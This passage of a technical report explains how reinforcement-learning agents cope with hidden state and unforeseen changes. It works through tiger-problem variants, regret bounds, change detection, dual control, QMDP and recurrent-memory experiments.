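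The agent will sometimes be wrong on new pictures. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on this game and found that when its first guess was wrong, it repeated the same guess indefinitely. DQN did worse on new pictures than an otherwise similar agent that worked through the labels by elimination, although both did equally well in training.

Suppose the evidence from training makes a new picture 60% likely to be a shirt and 40% likely to be a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" never finishes in 40% of such cases. An agent that tries "shirt" and then "coat" makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory should guess at random, and Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, or about 55% for "shirt" and 45% for "coat". It then makes about one wrong guess on average.

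The missing information is the rule that connects pictures to names. Many rules fit the training data but give different names to new pictures, and the agent cannot observe which rule is correct. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge). Each episode starts with a random draw of one complete MDP from those that fit the training data, with probabilities given by the agent's belief, and the agent has to act without knowing which MDP was drawn.

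In this problem, the best action can be one that the agent would never take if it knew which environment it was in, such as listening in the tiger problem. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better unless the robot reads unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95% of the time.

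Ghosh and colleagues approximated the epistemic POMDP by training four policies on different samples of a video game's training levels, penalising them for disagreeing, and combining them. With 200 training levels, the combined policy did better on new levels than a standard algorithm in three games and about equally well in a fourth. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and the theory similarly assumes that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior.

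### Rules that drift or jump

So far the rules have been fixed or have switched between listed alternatives. They can also change to any others of the same form, as when snow reduces the number of cars that get through a green light. Past data then becomes misleading, and the agent has to keep learning. Theorists measure its performance by dynamic regret, which is how much less reward it earns than an agent that always knows the current rules and follows the best policy for them.

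Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, limit the total change with two "variation budgets". The reward budget, Bᵣ, is the sum over the whole run of the largest change in any action's expected reward from each step to the next. The transition budget, Bₚ, is the same sum for the transition probabilities. If a green light's chance of clearing the queue falls from 90% to 60%, that adds 0.6 to Bₚ, because one probability falls by 0.3 and another rises by 0.3. The total is the same whether this happens overnight or over a month.

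Their algorithm estimates the rules from a sliding window of recent data and then plans optimistically, choosing the most favourable rules that are consistent with the estimates. Over T steps, its regret is at most proportional to

(Bᵣ + Bₚ)^(1/4) × T^(3/4),

ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. A window that spans a change mixes data from two sets of rules, and the mixture can make states look much harder to reach than they are under either set. Cheung and colleagues deal with this by making the planner more optimistic than usual. A second algorithm achieves the same bound without knowing the budgets in advance, by adjusting its settings as it goes.

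Wei and Luo, in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), improved the bound. They also needed no advance knowledge of how much the environment would change. In most of the settings they studied, regret is at most proportional to the smaller of

√(L × T) and Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

again ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. Here L is the number of changes and Δ is their total size. The approach takes an algorithm designed for fixed rules, runs copies of it over different lengths of time, tests whether their results are consistent with fixed rules, and restarts when they are not.

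Counting changes works better when they are few and sudden, and measuring their total size works better when change is gradual. For a run of a million steps with 10 sudden jumps of total size 5, the formula based on the number of changes gives about 3,200 and the one based on their size gives about 17,000, so the smaller figure applies. The formula from Cheung and colleagues gives about 47,000. These figures leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison. If the same total change were spread evenly over every step, L would be about a million and √(L × T) would also be about a million, which guarantees nothing if the reward per step is at most 1. The formula based on size would still give about 17,000.

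All these bounds grow more slowly than T if the total change stays limited, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero over a long run. If the rules keep changing by a fixed amount at every step, Δ grows in proportion to T and so do the bounds, which means the agent's average loss may never shrink towards zero. Because the bounds apply to the total loss over a long run, an agent could meet them while doing very badly for some time after each change.

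### False alarms and delay

An agent that restarts when the rules change has to decide how much evidence of a change to wait for. If it restarts after every surprise, it will often discard good data because of bad luck, but if it waits for certainty, it will keep using a false model after the rules have changed.

The tiger problem shows the size of this trade-off. Opening a door reveals where the tiger was, so the agent can check which of its earlier readings of the growls were correct. Suppose the accuracy of these readings suddenly falls from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the agent accepts one false alarm per 1,000 readings.

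A standard method, CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), keeps a running score. Each wrong reading adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.15), about 1.20, because it is more likely to come from a broken sensor. Each correct reading subtracts ln(0.85 ÷ 0.5), about 0.53, because it is more likely to come from a working sensor. The score never goes below zero. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 1000, about 6.9, false alarms will be at least 1,000 readings apart on average.

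While the sensor works, the score tends to fall and stays near zero. Once the sensor breaks, half the readings are wrong and the score rises by an average of 0.5 × 1.20 − 0.5 × 0.53, or about 0.337, per reading. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the broken and working sensors, a measure of how quickly data distinguishes them. At this rate, detection takes about 6.9 ÷ 0.337, or 20 readings. When false alarms have to be very rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than this ratio.

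Meanwhile, the agent keeps opening a door whenever it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. With a useless sensor, this takes four readings on average, so the agent opens about five doors before the alarm. It is about 97% confident each time but right only half the time, so it loses an average of 45 per door.

Because the detection delay depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, lowering that rate adds fairly little delay. Allowing only one false alarm per million readings would raise the delay from about 20 readings to about 41. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, the divergence would be only 0.072, and detection would take about 96 readings at the original false-alarm rate.

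This calculation assumes that the agent knows how a broken sensor would behave and can check its readings. Without checks, the agent may not be able to tell whether the sensor or the world has changed.

### When the truth has no prior probability

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data, so an agent that gives no probability to the environment's true rules will never come to believe them. If at least one hypothesis with a nonzero prior gives every observation a nonzero probability, the formula still produces a posterior, with no sign that anything is wrong.

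Suppose the tiger's growls are now correct 75% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 85% and 50%. After 1,000 checked readings, of which 750 are correct, the odds in favour of 85% are about 10⁴² to 1. The agent is nearly certain of 85% only because it fits the readings better than 50% does. In general, the agent's belief settles on whichever of its hypotheses makes predictions closest to the truth, even if none is close.

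The error also affects the agent's decisions. With a lead of two growls, the agent is 97% confident and expects an average reward of about 6.7 for opening the door. But it is right only 90% of the time, so it loses 1 on average, in addition to the penalties for listening. If it waited for a lead of three, its average reward for opening the door would be about 6, but under its model it has no reason to wait.

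A prior covering every accuracy from 50% to 100% would solve the problem here, because the agent's belief would approach 75%. But a designer can widen the prior in this way only along dimensions that the model already has. Reserving some probability for "something else" is not enough, because Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of each observation under "something else", and planning requires the effects of each action in that case.

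If an observation is impossible under every hypothesis in the agent's model, the divisor in Bayes' rule becomes zero and the agent cannot compute a new belief. The agent can then detect that its model is wrong, but the rule does not specify what to add.

### Discovering unknown actions

*MDPs with Unawareness*, by Halpern, Rong and Saxena, models an agent that is unaware of some of the actions it needs. The model adds an "explore" action, which may reveal a new action. The probability that it does is D(j, t), where j is the number of actions still to be found and t is the number of attempts since the last discovery. Once the agent has found an action, it can try it and learn its effects in the usual way.

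"MDPs with Unawareness" proves that an agent that starts out unaware of some of its actions can learn to act almost optimally if and only if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is infinite. Here D(1, t) is the probability that the agent finds the last undiscovered action on its t-th attempt, given that the earlier attempts failed. If the sum is finite, there is a fixed positive probability that the agent will never find that action, however long it looks and whatever algorithm it uses.

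The agent can therefore still find the action with probability 1 when its chance of success falls with each attempt, as long as the chance does not fall too fast. Suppose the chance is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The sum of these chances is infinite, and the probability of having found nothing after T attempts is 1/(T + 1), so 99 attempts give a 99% chance of success. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action, even with unlimited time.

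The agent may also not know whether any actions remain to be found, so after finding five, it cannot tell whether to keep exploring or make the best of those five. Halpern, Rong and Saxena give an algorithm, URMAX, that does not need to know how many actions remain. Conversely, *MDPs with Unawareness* points out that the impossibility result holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action would bring. Similarly, a mathematician may know how valuable a proof of a famous conjecture would be but have no idea how to write it.

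The theorem is hard to apply to a real system because nobody knows D. It also assumes that exploring can produce the missing action. The traffic controller has no option to turn every light red, so its chance of discovering that action is zero however much it explores.

An expert may be able to supply possibilities that are missing from an agent's model. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes and Lascarides, 2018) describes an agent that learns from its own experience and from messages in which an expert can mention a variable or action the agent has never represented. The agent then adds it to its model and re-estimates which variables influence which others. In simulations, the agent reached optimal policies even when it was initially unaware of factors critical to the task. This approach avoids the limits of Bayesian updating because the new possibility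 comes from outside the agent's model. But the expert must already have the concept, and when an event is truly unforeseen, there may be no such expert.

### What a successful agent must have learned

Many reinforcement learning agents have no explicit model. They learn which actions earn reward without being trained to predict what happens next. Several theorems suggest that these agents still face the problem of a wrong model, because any agent that adapts well enough must have learned a model implicitly.

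In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent performs well after a wide range of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model from its behaviour. This model records which variables influence which others and how strongly. The reconstruction is exact in almost all environments if the agent is optimal after every change, and if the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

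The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides each night whether to send lorries to grit the roads, which is worthwhile if the chance of ice is above 50%. Now suppose someone tells the agent that they will flood the roads on a fraction q of nights, making ice certain on those nights. If the agent starts sending lorries when q reaches 37.5%, then the ordinary chance of ice must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. By combining many changes of this kind, Richens and Everitt can work out the probabilities of all the variables that affect the outcome, and how they influence one another.

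The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every change of a certain type to every relevant variable. It also knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that this only makes the task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told must have learned at least as much. The agent's decision can affect only the reward, not the environment. This assumption holds for gritting, which does not change the weather, but fails for a traffic light, which changes the traffic. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan extends the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

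Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent can see the whole state, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. It receives goals made up of up to n steps, and its probability of achieving each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can observe its choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

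√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Their method gives the agent a choice of bets. For example, the agent succeeds if it presses A and a queue then clears at most 70 times in 100 green lights, or if it presses B and the queue then clears more than 70 times. The button it chooses shows which outcome is more likely under the model implicit in its policy. Varying the threshold of 70 shows where the agent's choice switches, which gives an estimate of the probability that a green light clears the queue.

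If a transition has a probability of 50%, δ is 0.1 and goals have 101 steps, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. With 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.7 points. But for a transition with a probability of 1%, the bound at 101 steps is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability, so the agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Under the theorem, the agent must know common events well, but not the rare ones that might matter most in an emergency. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any transition probabilities.

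#### Extensions to partial observability

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know when it cannot see the whole state. Three papers from 2026 address this question, and the answer depends on what the agent has to achieve.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the hidden transition probabilities can still be recovered from an agent that sometimes acts at random, provided that δ is below one half. This holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent must have the right probabilities to choose the likelier of two bets about hidden events, but after that it can move at random and may succeed without ever knowing it. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result would fail if the goals referred only to observations. An agent that always received the same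 observation could achieve every possible goal of that kind without knowing anything about the underlying states.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses bets about future observations, which are closer to what a real agent could be trained on. Success at these bets requires the agent to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 85% chance of following one and a 15% chance of following the other. An agent whose memory treats them alike will win half its bets on average, when it could have won 85%. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret cannot often confuse such histories, so it needs something like a belief. Its success still does not, in general, reveal the hidden rules, because different rules can produce exactly the same observations.

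The result from Yamin and colleagues applies to an agent that is not told which of several sets of rules is in force. If two sets of rules require different actions in the same visible state, and every good policy is likely to pass through that state, then the memory of an agent that does well under both must differ between them. This applies to hidden modes that stay fixed during an episode. If two modes call for the same actions, the agent's memory need not differ between them.

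These theorems describe agents that already succeed, and do not show that any training method will produce such an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that a model recovered from an agent's behaviour need not correspond to anything identifiable inside it. The theorems also cover only changes to variables and rules specified in advance. Richens and Everitt note that adding new variables to the environment does not fit naturally into their framework. An agent could therefore satisfy every condition of their theorem and still have no representation of something outside those variables, such as a protest march.

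## Theory: why the three stages cannot be solved one at a time

Designers would like to build an agent's observation modelling, goal selection and action selection separately. Control theorists have proved that, for one important class of systems, designers can separate estimation from action without any loss of performance. The conditions for that result help explain why separate design fails elsewhere.

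### Where separation works

Suppose an autopilot has to keep a boat on a straight line, using only noisy measurements of the boat's distance from the line, x. The system is linear, meaning the next distance is a weighted sum of the current distance, the rudder command u and a random disturbance. The designer knows the weights. The noise is Gaussian, so it follows a bell curve. The objective to minimize is quadratic, a sum of the squares of the distance and of the rudder command.

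Under these conditions, the separation principle gives the best controller in two parts. A Kalman filter, which is the belief update for linear systems with Gaussian noise, turns the measurements into an estimate x̂ of the distance. The controller then sets u = K × x̂, where K is the same number the designer would use if the boat's position were visible. K depends on the boat and the cost, whatever the quality of the sensor. The filter depends only on the boat and the noise, so it would stay the same if the owner put more weight on saving fuel.

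This works because no rudder command can make the boat's position easier to estimate. A command moves the boat and the estimate by the same known amount, so the error in the estimate stays the same. If the variance of the error is 4 before a measurement and the sensor's noise has a variance of 1, the variance afterwards is 4 × 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, whichever way the boat turned. With a quadratic cost, this remaining uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected cost whatever the controller does, so the controller can ignore it.

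The proof is harder than this explanation suggests. In *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) describe a common mistake in early papers, which assumed without proof that the error does not depend on the controller. If the command is a nonlinear function of the measurements, the signals in the loop are no longer Gaussian, and the proof must show that the controller cannot extract extra information from them. Georgiou and Lindquist show this for controllers whose feedback equations have exactly one solution for each possible noise path.

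The tiger problem meets none of these conditions. Its payoffs are not quadratic, its state has only two possible values, and the agent learns about the tiger's location by listening but not by doing nothing.

### Actions that also gather information

Separation can fail even for the boat if the autopilot doesn't know how strongly the rudder acts. In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum gave the name "dual control" to problems in which an action both pursues the goal and affects what the controller learns. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a system that is almost as simple as possible. In a slightly simplified form, it is

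x′ = x + b × u + noise,

where x′ is the next distance and b, the strength of the control, is unknown. A change in b could also be an unforeseen event, such as damage to the rudder.

Suppose the boat is 1 metre off course and the controller's estimate of b is 1, with a variance of 9. The noise has a variance of 1, and there is no penalty for moving the rudder. Klenske and Hennig describe two simple controllers. A certainty-equivalent controller treats its estimate as the truth, following the separation principle, and chooses u = −1. A cautious controller takes its uncertainty about b into account, minimises the expected squared distance from the course at the next step, and chooses u = −1 ÷ (1 + 9) = −0.1.

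| Command | Expected squared distance at the next step | Variance of the estimate of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (certainty-equivalent) | 10.0 | 0.90 |
| −0.1 (cautious) | 1.9 | 8.26 |
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.0 | 9.00 |

The certainty-equivalent controller takes a large risk and, by accident, learns a lot about b. The cautious controller does best at the next step but learns almost nothing. If it becomes less certain of b, it acts and learns even less, and in the extreme it does neither, however far off course the boat drifts. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

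A controller that plans at least two steps ahead can account for how a larger command now would make the next one more accurate. Klenske and Hennig calculated the average cost over two steps for one example and found that it was lowest for commands on either side of zero, so a deliberate nudge was better than no action. Even for two steps, the cost has no exact formula, so they estimated it by random sampling. According to *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), exact dual control is still feasible only for relatively small problems.

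### A planner that expects to find out anyway

Some planners keep a correct belief but ignore the effect of actions on what the agent will learn. The best-known is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It first solves the easier problem in which the agent can see the state, giving a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. It then averages these values over the belief:

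Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a)

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is.

Suppose the tiger problem has an extra action, "wait", which gives zero reward and no information, and that the discount factor is 0.95. An agent that could see the tiger would receive a reward of 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200. QMDP therefore values any action at its immediate reward plus 190 (0.95 × 200). The table compares these values at a belief of 50% with the correct ones for an agent that never sees the tiger.

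| Action | Immediate reward | QMDP's value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 190 | 18.4 |
| Listen | −1 | 189 | 19.4 |
| Open a door | −45 | 145 | −26.6 |

QMDP chooses to wait. Waiting leaves the belief at 50%, so QMDP makes the same choice at every step and earns nothing. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP never underestimates what the agent can achieve. Here its estimate is about ten times the achievable value.

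Without the "wait" action, QMDP happens to solve the tiger problem correctly. The agent listens because that loses the least reward while it waits for the revelation it expects at the next step. It opens a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, as the best policy does. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, say that planners of this type never listen in the tiger problem, but their own formula does not support this. In their version, the prize gives a reward of 100, the tiger's door gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals the tiger. Under the formula, listening has a value of 99 and opening a door has a value of 50.

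The other example is more convincing. A drone is looking for a car in a grid of nine cells. It can move to a neighbouring cell for a penalty of 1 or, for a penalty of 2, climb high enough to see the whole grid. A planner that expects to learn the car's location after its next action anyway has no reason to climb.

QMDP can still work well when information arrives without any effort from the agent. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used it to drive a simulated car, where the main uncertainty was what other road users would do. Road users usually reveal this within seconds, whatever the car does. On 272 difficult scenes, Vec-QMDP scored slightly higher than a planner that did not make QMDP's assumption, and it took 14 milliseconds per decision instead of 259.

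Jin and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP cannot fully account for actions taken to gather information. They partly compensated for this in RockSample, a standard test in which a robot has to find out which rocks are valuable, by adding a reward for reducing uncertainty. Their planner then scored 16.8, compared with 13.4 for an established POMDP planner. But such a reward also encourages the agent to find out things that make no difference to its task, so the designer has to decide which uncertainties matter for a given goal, and how much.

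### What a goal allows the agent to forget

A full belief covers every variable in the model, which is usually far too much to store or learn. Practical agents keep a summary of their history, and whether a summary is good enough depends on the goal. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define when a summary loses nothing that matters. They call it an information state if it meets two conditions:

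- It predicts the expected reward of each action as well as the full history does.
- It predicts its own next value, given the action, as well as the full history does.

An agent that plans using an information state can do as well as one that remembers everything. The full belief is always an information state. In the boat example, the estimate x̂ is enough on its own, and in the tiger problem, it is enough to know how many more growls came from the left than from the right.

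The summary need not predict the agent's observations. Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which the state has two independent components and the reward depends on only one of them. That component is an information state by itself, and the agent can forget the other even though it appears in every observation. They note that similar problems arise in queue control.

For example, suppose a traffic controller's goal is to minimise average waiting time, so its reward is −1 per step for each waiting car. Suppose also that cars arrive at random at known rates and are otherwise identical. The queue lengths are then an information state, and the controller can discard everything else, including the type of each vehicle.

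Now suppose the city also wants the controller to prioritize ambulances and sets the penalty for a waiting ambulance at 100 per step. Five vehicles are waiting on the side road and five on the main road, and one of the ten is an ambulance. If the controller keeps the main road green, the side road contributes −5 to the reward when the ambulance is on the main road and −104 when it is on the side road. A controller that stores only queue lengths has the same summary in both cases and must treat them alike. Retraining its policy on the new reward function cannot help, because the summary does not record which road the ambulance is on.

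Subramanian and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from an imperfect summary. Suppose its predictions of the reward are never wrong by more than ε, and its predictions of its own next value are wrong by at most δ, on a suitable measure of distance between probability distributions. Over T steps, the agent then loses at most

2 × [ T × ε + (T − 1) × ρ × δ ],

where ρ measures how much the estimated future reward varies with the summary. For average waiting time, both errors are zero. With the ambulance, no single prediction can be within less than 49.5 of both −5 and −104, so ε is at least 49.5. Over ten steps, the guarantee then allows a loss of 990 or more. The actual loss could be much smaller, but the theorem no longer offers any useful assurance.

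Some summaries remain sufficient when the goal changes. In another of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, an agent deciding when to stop a machine for inspection needs to remember only the machine's condition after its last inspection or repair and how long ago that was. This is still enough if the cost of repairs changes, or if the machine starts to wear out at a different constant rate. A designer who expects goals to change can also have the agent store more than the current goal requires, but has to guess which details will matter for future goals.

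### Accurate models and useful models

The same dependence appears when an agent learns a world model. Developers usually train the model to predict what will happen next, then use it to find actions that earn reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model can get better at prediction without getting better at helping the agent find those actions.

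One study compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 learned models of cartpole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, more accurate models tended to lead to higher reward. On data that covered the whole range of possible situations, there was no clear relationship.

Lambert and colleagues then searched for a model that made good predictions but led to bad decisions. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the model's predictions on its test data became slightly better. The altered model differed just enough at one point in the run to cause a bad action. This shows that a good prediction score does not guarantee good decisions. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such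 a model, because they searched for this one deliberately.

A model trained to predict observations may miss what matters for the task because its capacity is limited. A perfect model would not have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts images. Most of the pixels belong to the background, so the model can reduce its average error most by predicting the background well, even if only a small moving object matters for the task.

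Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to data close to the best course of action. This helped the agent learn cartpole from less data, but the designer already had to know the best course of action, which is what the agent was supposed to find. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Mismatched No More* by training the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. Their algorithm performed about as well as earlier methods overall and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

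However, a model that fits one task closely may be less useful after the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* argues that a mismatch is often tolerable when the task stays the same, because the model needs to be accurate only in the situations the agent usually meets. After a change, the agent may have to rely on the model in situations that were rare in its training.

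### An inverted sensor

The following variant of the tiger problem, devised for this report, combines partial observability with an unforeseen event. Without warning, a fault inverts the agent's hearing, so that it now hears growls from the wrong side 85% of the time. In the agent's model, this fault has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and is permanent.

A change detector that monitors only the growls cannot detect that the sensor is inverted. The tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and a working sensor with the tiger on the left produces the same pattern of growls as an inverted sensor with the tiger on the right. The probability of hearing two growls from the left, for example, is (0.7225 + 0.0225) ÷ 2, or about 37%, whether or not the sensor is inverted.

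The agent can discover the fault only by opening doors. After two growls from the left, it opens the right-hand door, expecting an average reward of 6.7. With an inverted sensor, the tiger is behind that door 97% of the time, and the average reward is about −97. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version of the problem, the agent hears a growl from a random side after opening a door, so only the reward shows where the tiger was. The standard belief update uses only observations, so the agent will not notice the fault, even while losing 100 at almost every door, unless it also treats the reward as an observation.

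A loss has a probability of 97% if the sensor is inverted and 3% if it is working. Each loss after two matching growls therefore multiplies the odds of inversion by 0.7225 ÷ 0.0225, or about 32:

| Losses in a row | Odds of inversion | Belief that the sensor is inverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | about 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 2 | about 1 to 1 | 51% |
| 3 | about 33 to 1 | 97% |

After two losses, further listening is useless, because the agent doesn't know whether to trust the growls or reverse them. Opening a door would nearly settle the question, but the agent would lose about 44 on average by doing so. Whether accepting that loss is worthwhile depends on how much the agent values future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, all future play is worth only about 19, even to an agent that knows the condition of its sensor, so an agent that can wait without penalty should wait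 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, future play is worth about 106, and the agent should open another door. An engineer therefore could not design the diagnostic part of this agent without knowing the agent's objective.

#### The same losses from a different cause

Swapped payoffs would produce the same losses. Suppose the sensor works, but opening the door with the tiger now gives a reward of 10 and opening the other door gives −100. After two growls from the left, opening the right-hand door again loses 100 with 97% probability. The two explanations predict exactly the same growls and rewards, so an agent that initially considers them equally likely always will.

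This does not matter for an agent whose only goal is to collect reward, since it should open the door on the side of the growls under either explanation. It could store that rule and earn as much as before the change.

Now suppose the agent's goal changes to telling someone where the tiger is. After two growls from the left, the tiger is probably on the right if the sensor is inverted, but on the left if the payoffs have been swapped. The agent can't work out which answer to give from its earlier experience, however long it has been earning good rewards. It needs a different kind of evidence, such as a look behind an open door. If it had stored only the successful rule, it would also have no record that there were two explanations.

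### Can a single planner solve the whole problem?

Some decision theorists would object that dividing the problem into three stages causes the difficulty. A single planner could keep a joint belief about the tiger, the sensor and the payoffs, and choose the actions that maximise expected future reward. It would need no separate rules for diagnosing faults. The calculations for the inverted sensor use this approach, and they give the right answer both when the agent should test its sensor and when it should give up.

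In principle, this objection is correct. Dual control and the Bayes-adaptive MDP are both versions of the single planner, and no other agent with the same beliefs and information could achieve a higher expected reward. But this approach works only if the planner's prior covers the event and the computation is feasible.

An agent whose prior gives no probability to an inverted sensor can never diagnose one. With a working sensor, the probability of three losses in a row after matching growls is about 1 in 36,000, yet after three such losses the agent still expects an average reward of 6.7 from the fourth door. The prior must also give some probability to swapped payoffs. Otherwise, when the payoffs are swapped, the agent will confidently diagnose an inverted sensor and be wrong about where the tiger is.

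Even limited knowledge about what is missing can help. In an example from *MDPs with Unawareness*, an agent starts out unaware of all the useful actions, and each additional action gives a higher reward than the one before. If the agent knows an upper limit on the number of actions, it can find them all with high probability in time polynomial in that limit. Without a limit, there might always be a better action to find. But someone has to supply the limit, and there is no obvious equivalent for events in general.

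The computation is demanding even for small problems. In their survey of reinforcement learning, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent that has a fixed number of plays on a row of gambling machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. The agent's belief depends only on how often it has played each machine and how often that machine has paid out. A planner can work backwards from the last play to find the best choice for every possible record of plays and payouts. With 100 plays, there are about 4.6 million possible records for two machines, which a computer can handle easily, and about 3 × 10²² for ten machines.

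This problem has a shortcut when the agent discounts future rewards and can play indefinitely. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain, the statistician John Gittins showed how to calculate an index for each machine separately, combining its expected payout with the value of learning more about it. Always playing the machine with the highest index is optimal. This separates the problem by machine and not by stage, since each index still combines what the agent knows with what it wants. It also requires the other machines to stay the same while the agent plays one of them, but traffic at neighbouring junctions keeps changing.

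Larger problems require approximations, which often undervalue information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that look most promising so far. POMCP would gather information exactly when it should if it had unlimited time, but with limited time it tends to neglect actions such as listening, because they delay the reward and help only if the right actions follow. Even with a perfect model of the tiger problem, the planner can therefore open a door too early because it has not had enough time to work out the value of listening.

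## Experiments on memory and learned models

An agent without an accurate model cannot compute a belief, so it has to learn from experience what to keep from its history. Experiments in which the rules never change show how well agents do this when partial observability is the only difficulty.

### How a network summarises a history

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, h, and computes a new list from the old one and the latest observation, much as the belief update computes a new belief from the old one. In the tiger problem, the network needs only one number, to which it can add 1 for a growl from the left and subtract 1 for a growl from the right. Each growl shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) (about 1.73), so later layers can convert this count into the exact belief.

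The count also has to return to zero when the agent opens a door. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network, can learn to do this. Its update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × cₜ,

where cₜ is a proposed new value and the gate zₜ is between 0 and 1. Because the gate depends on the latest input, it can rise to 1 when a door opens and wipe the old count. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) also uses gates.

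The linear recurrent unit (LRU), part of a newer family called state-space models, has no gate. It multiplies each stored number by a fixed factor λ, whose size is below 1, and adds the new input. An observation from 100 steps ago keeps 37% of its original weight if the factor is 0.99, but only 0.6% if it is 0.95. The update cannot reset the count when a door opens, so later layers have to compensate. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such simple updates can still track a hidden state.

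A transformer stores a window of recent observations and actions instead of a running summary. At each decision, it calculates how much weight to give each item in the window. In the tiger problem, it could give equal weight to every growl since it last opened a door and ignore the rest. The window keeps every item in full, but anything older is lost, and the computation grows with the square of the window's length.

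In a model-free agent, which learns to act without learning to predict its environment, training shapes the memory only to help the agent earn or estimate reward. In a latent world model, training also shapes the memory to predict what will happen next. Neither kind of network has to produce a probability for each state, so its memory can serve the same purpose as a belief without being one in the strict sense.

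### Early tests on flickering screens

An early test of recurrent memory used Atari video games. DQN, the algorithm that repeated its wrong guesses in the clothing game, normally receives the last four screens, which are enough to show how fast objects are moving. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) replaced one of DQN's layers with an LSTM and supplied one screen at a time. To hide information, they blanked out each screen with probability 0.5.

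On flickering Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the recurrent agent averaged 12.1 and the ordinary DQN agent averaged −9.9. But on nine other flickering games, the recurrent agent was never significantly better, and on Beam Rider it was significantly worse, with 618 points to 1,686. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence had no systematic advantage over stacking recent screens. This is not surprising, because a ball that disappears for one screen usually reappears within a few more, and ten screens in a row would all be blank only about once in 1,000 times.

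Recurrence was more useful when conditions changed after training. Hausknecht and Stone trained a recurrent agent and a non-recurrent agent on normal games and then made the screens flicker. Both did much worse, but the recurrent agent kept a larger share of its original score at every level of flickering.

### Recurrent agents as a baseline

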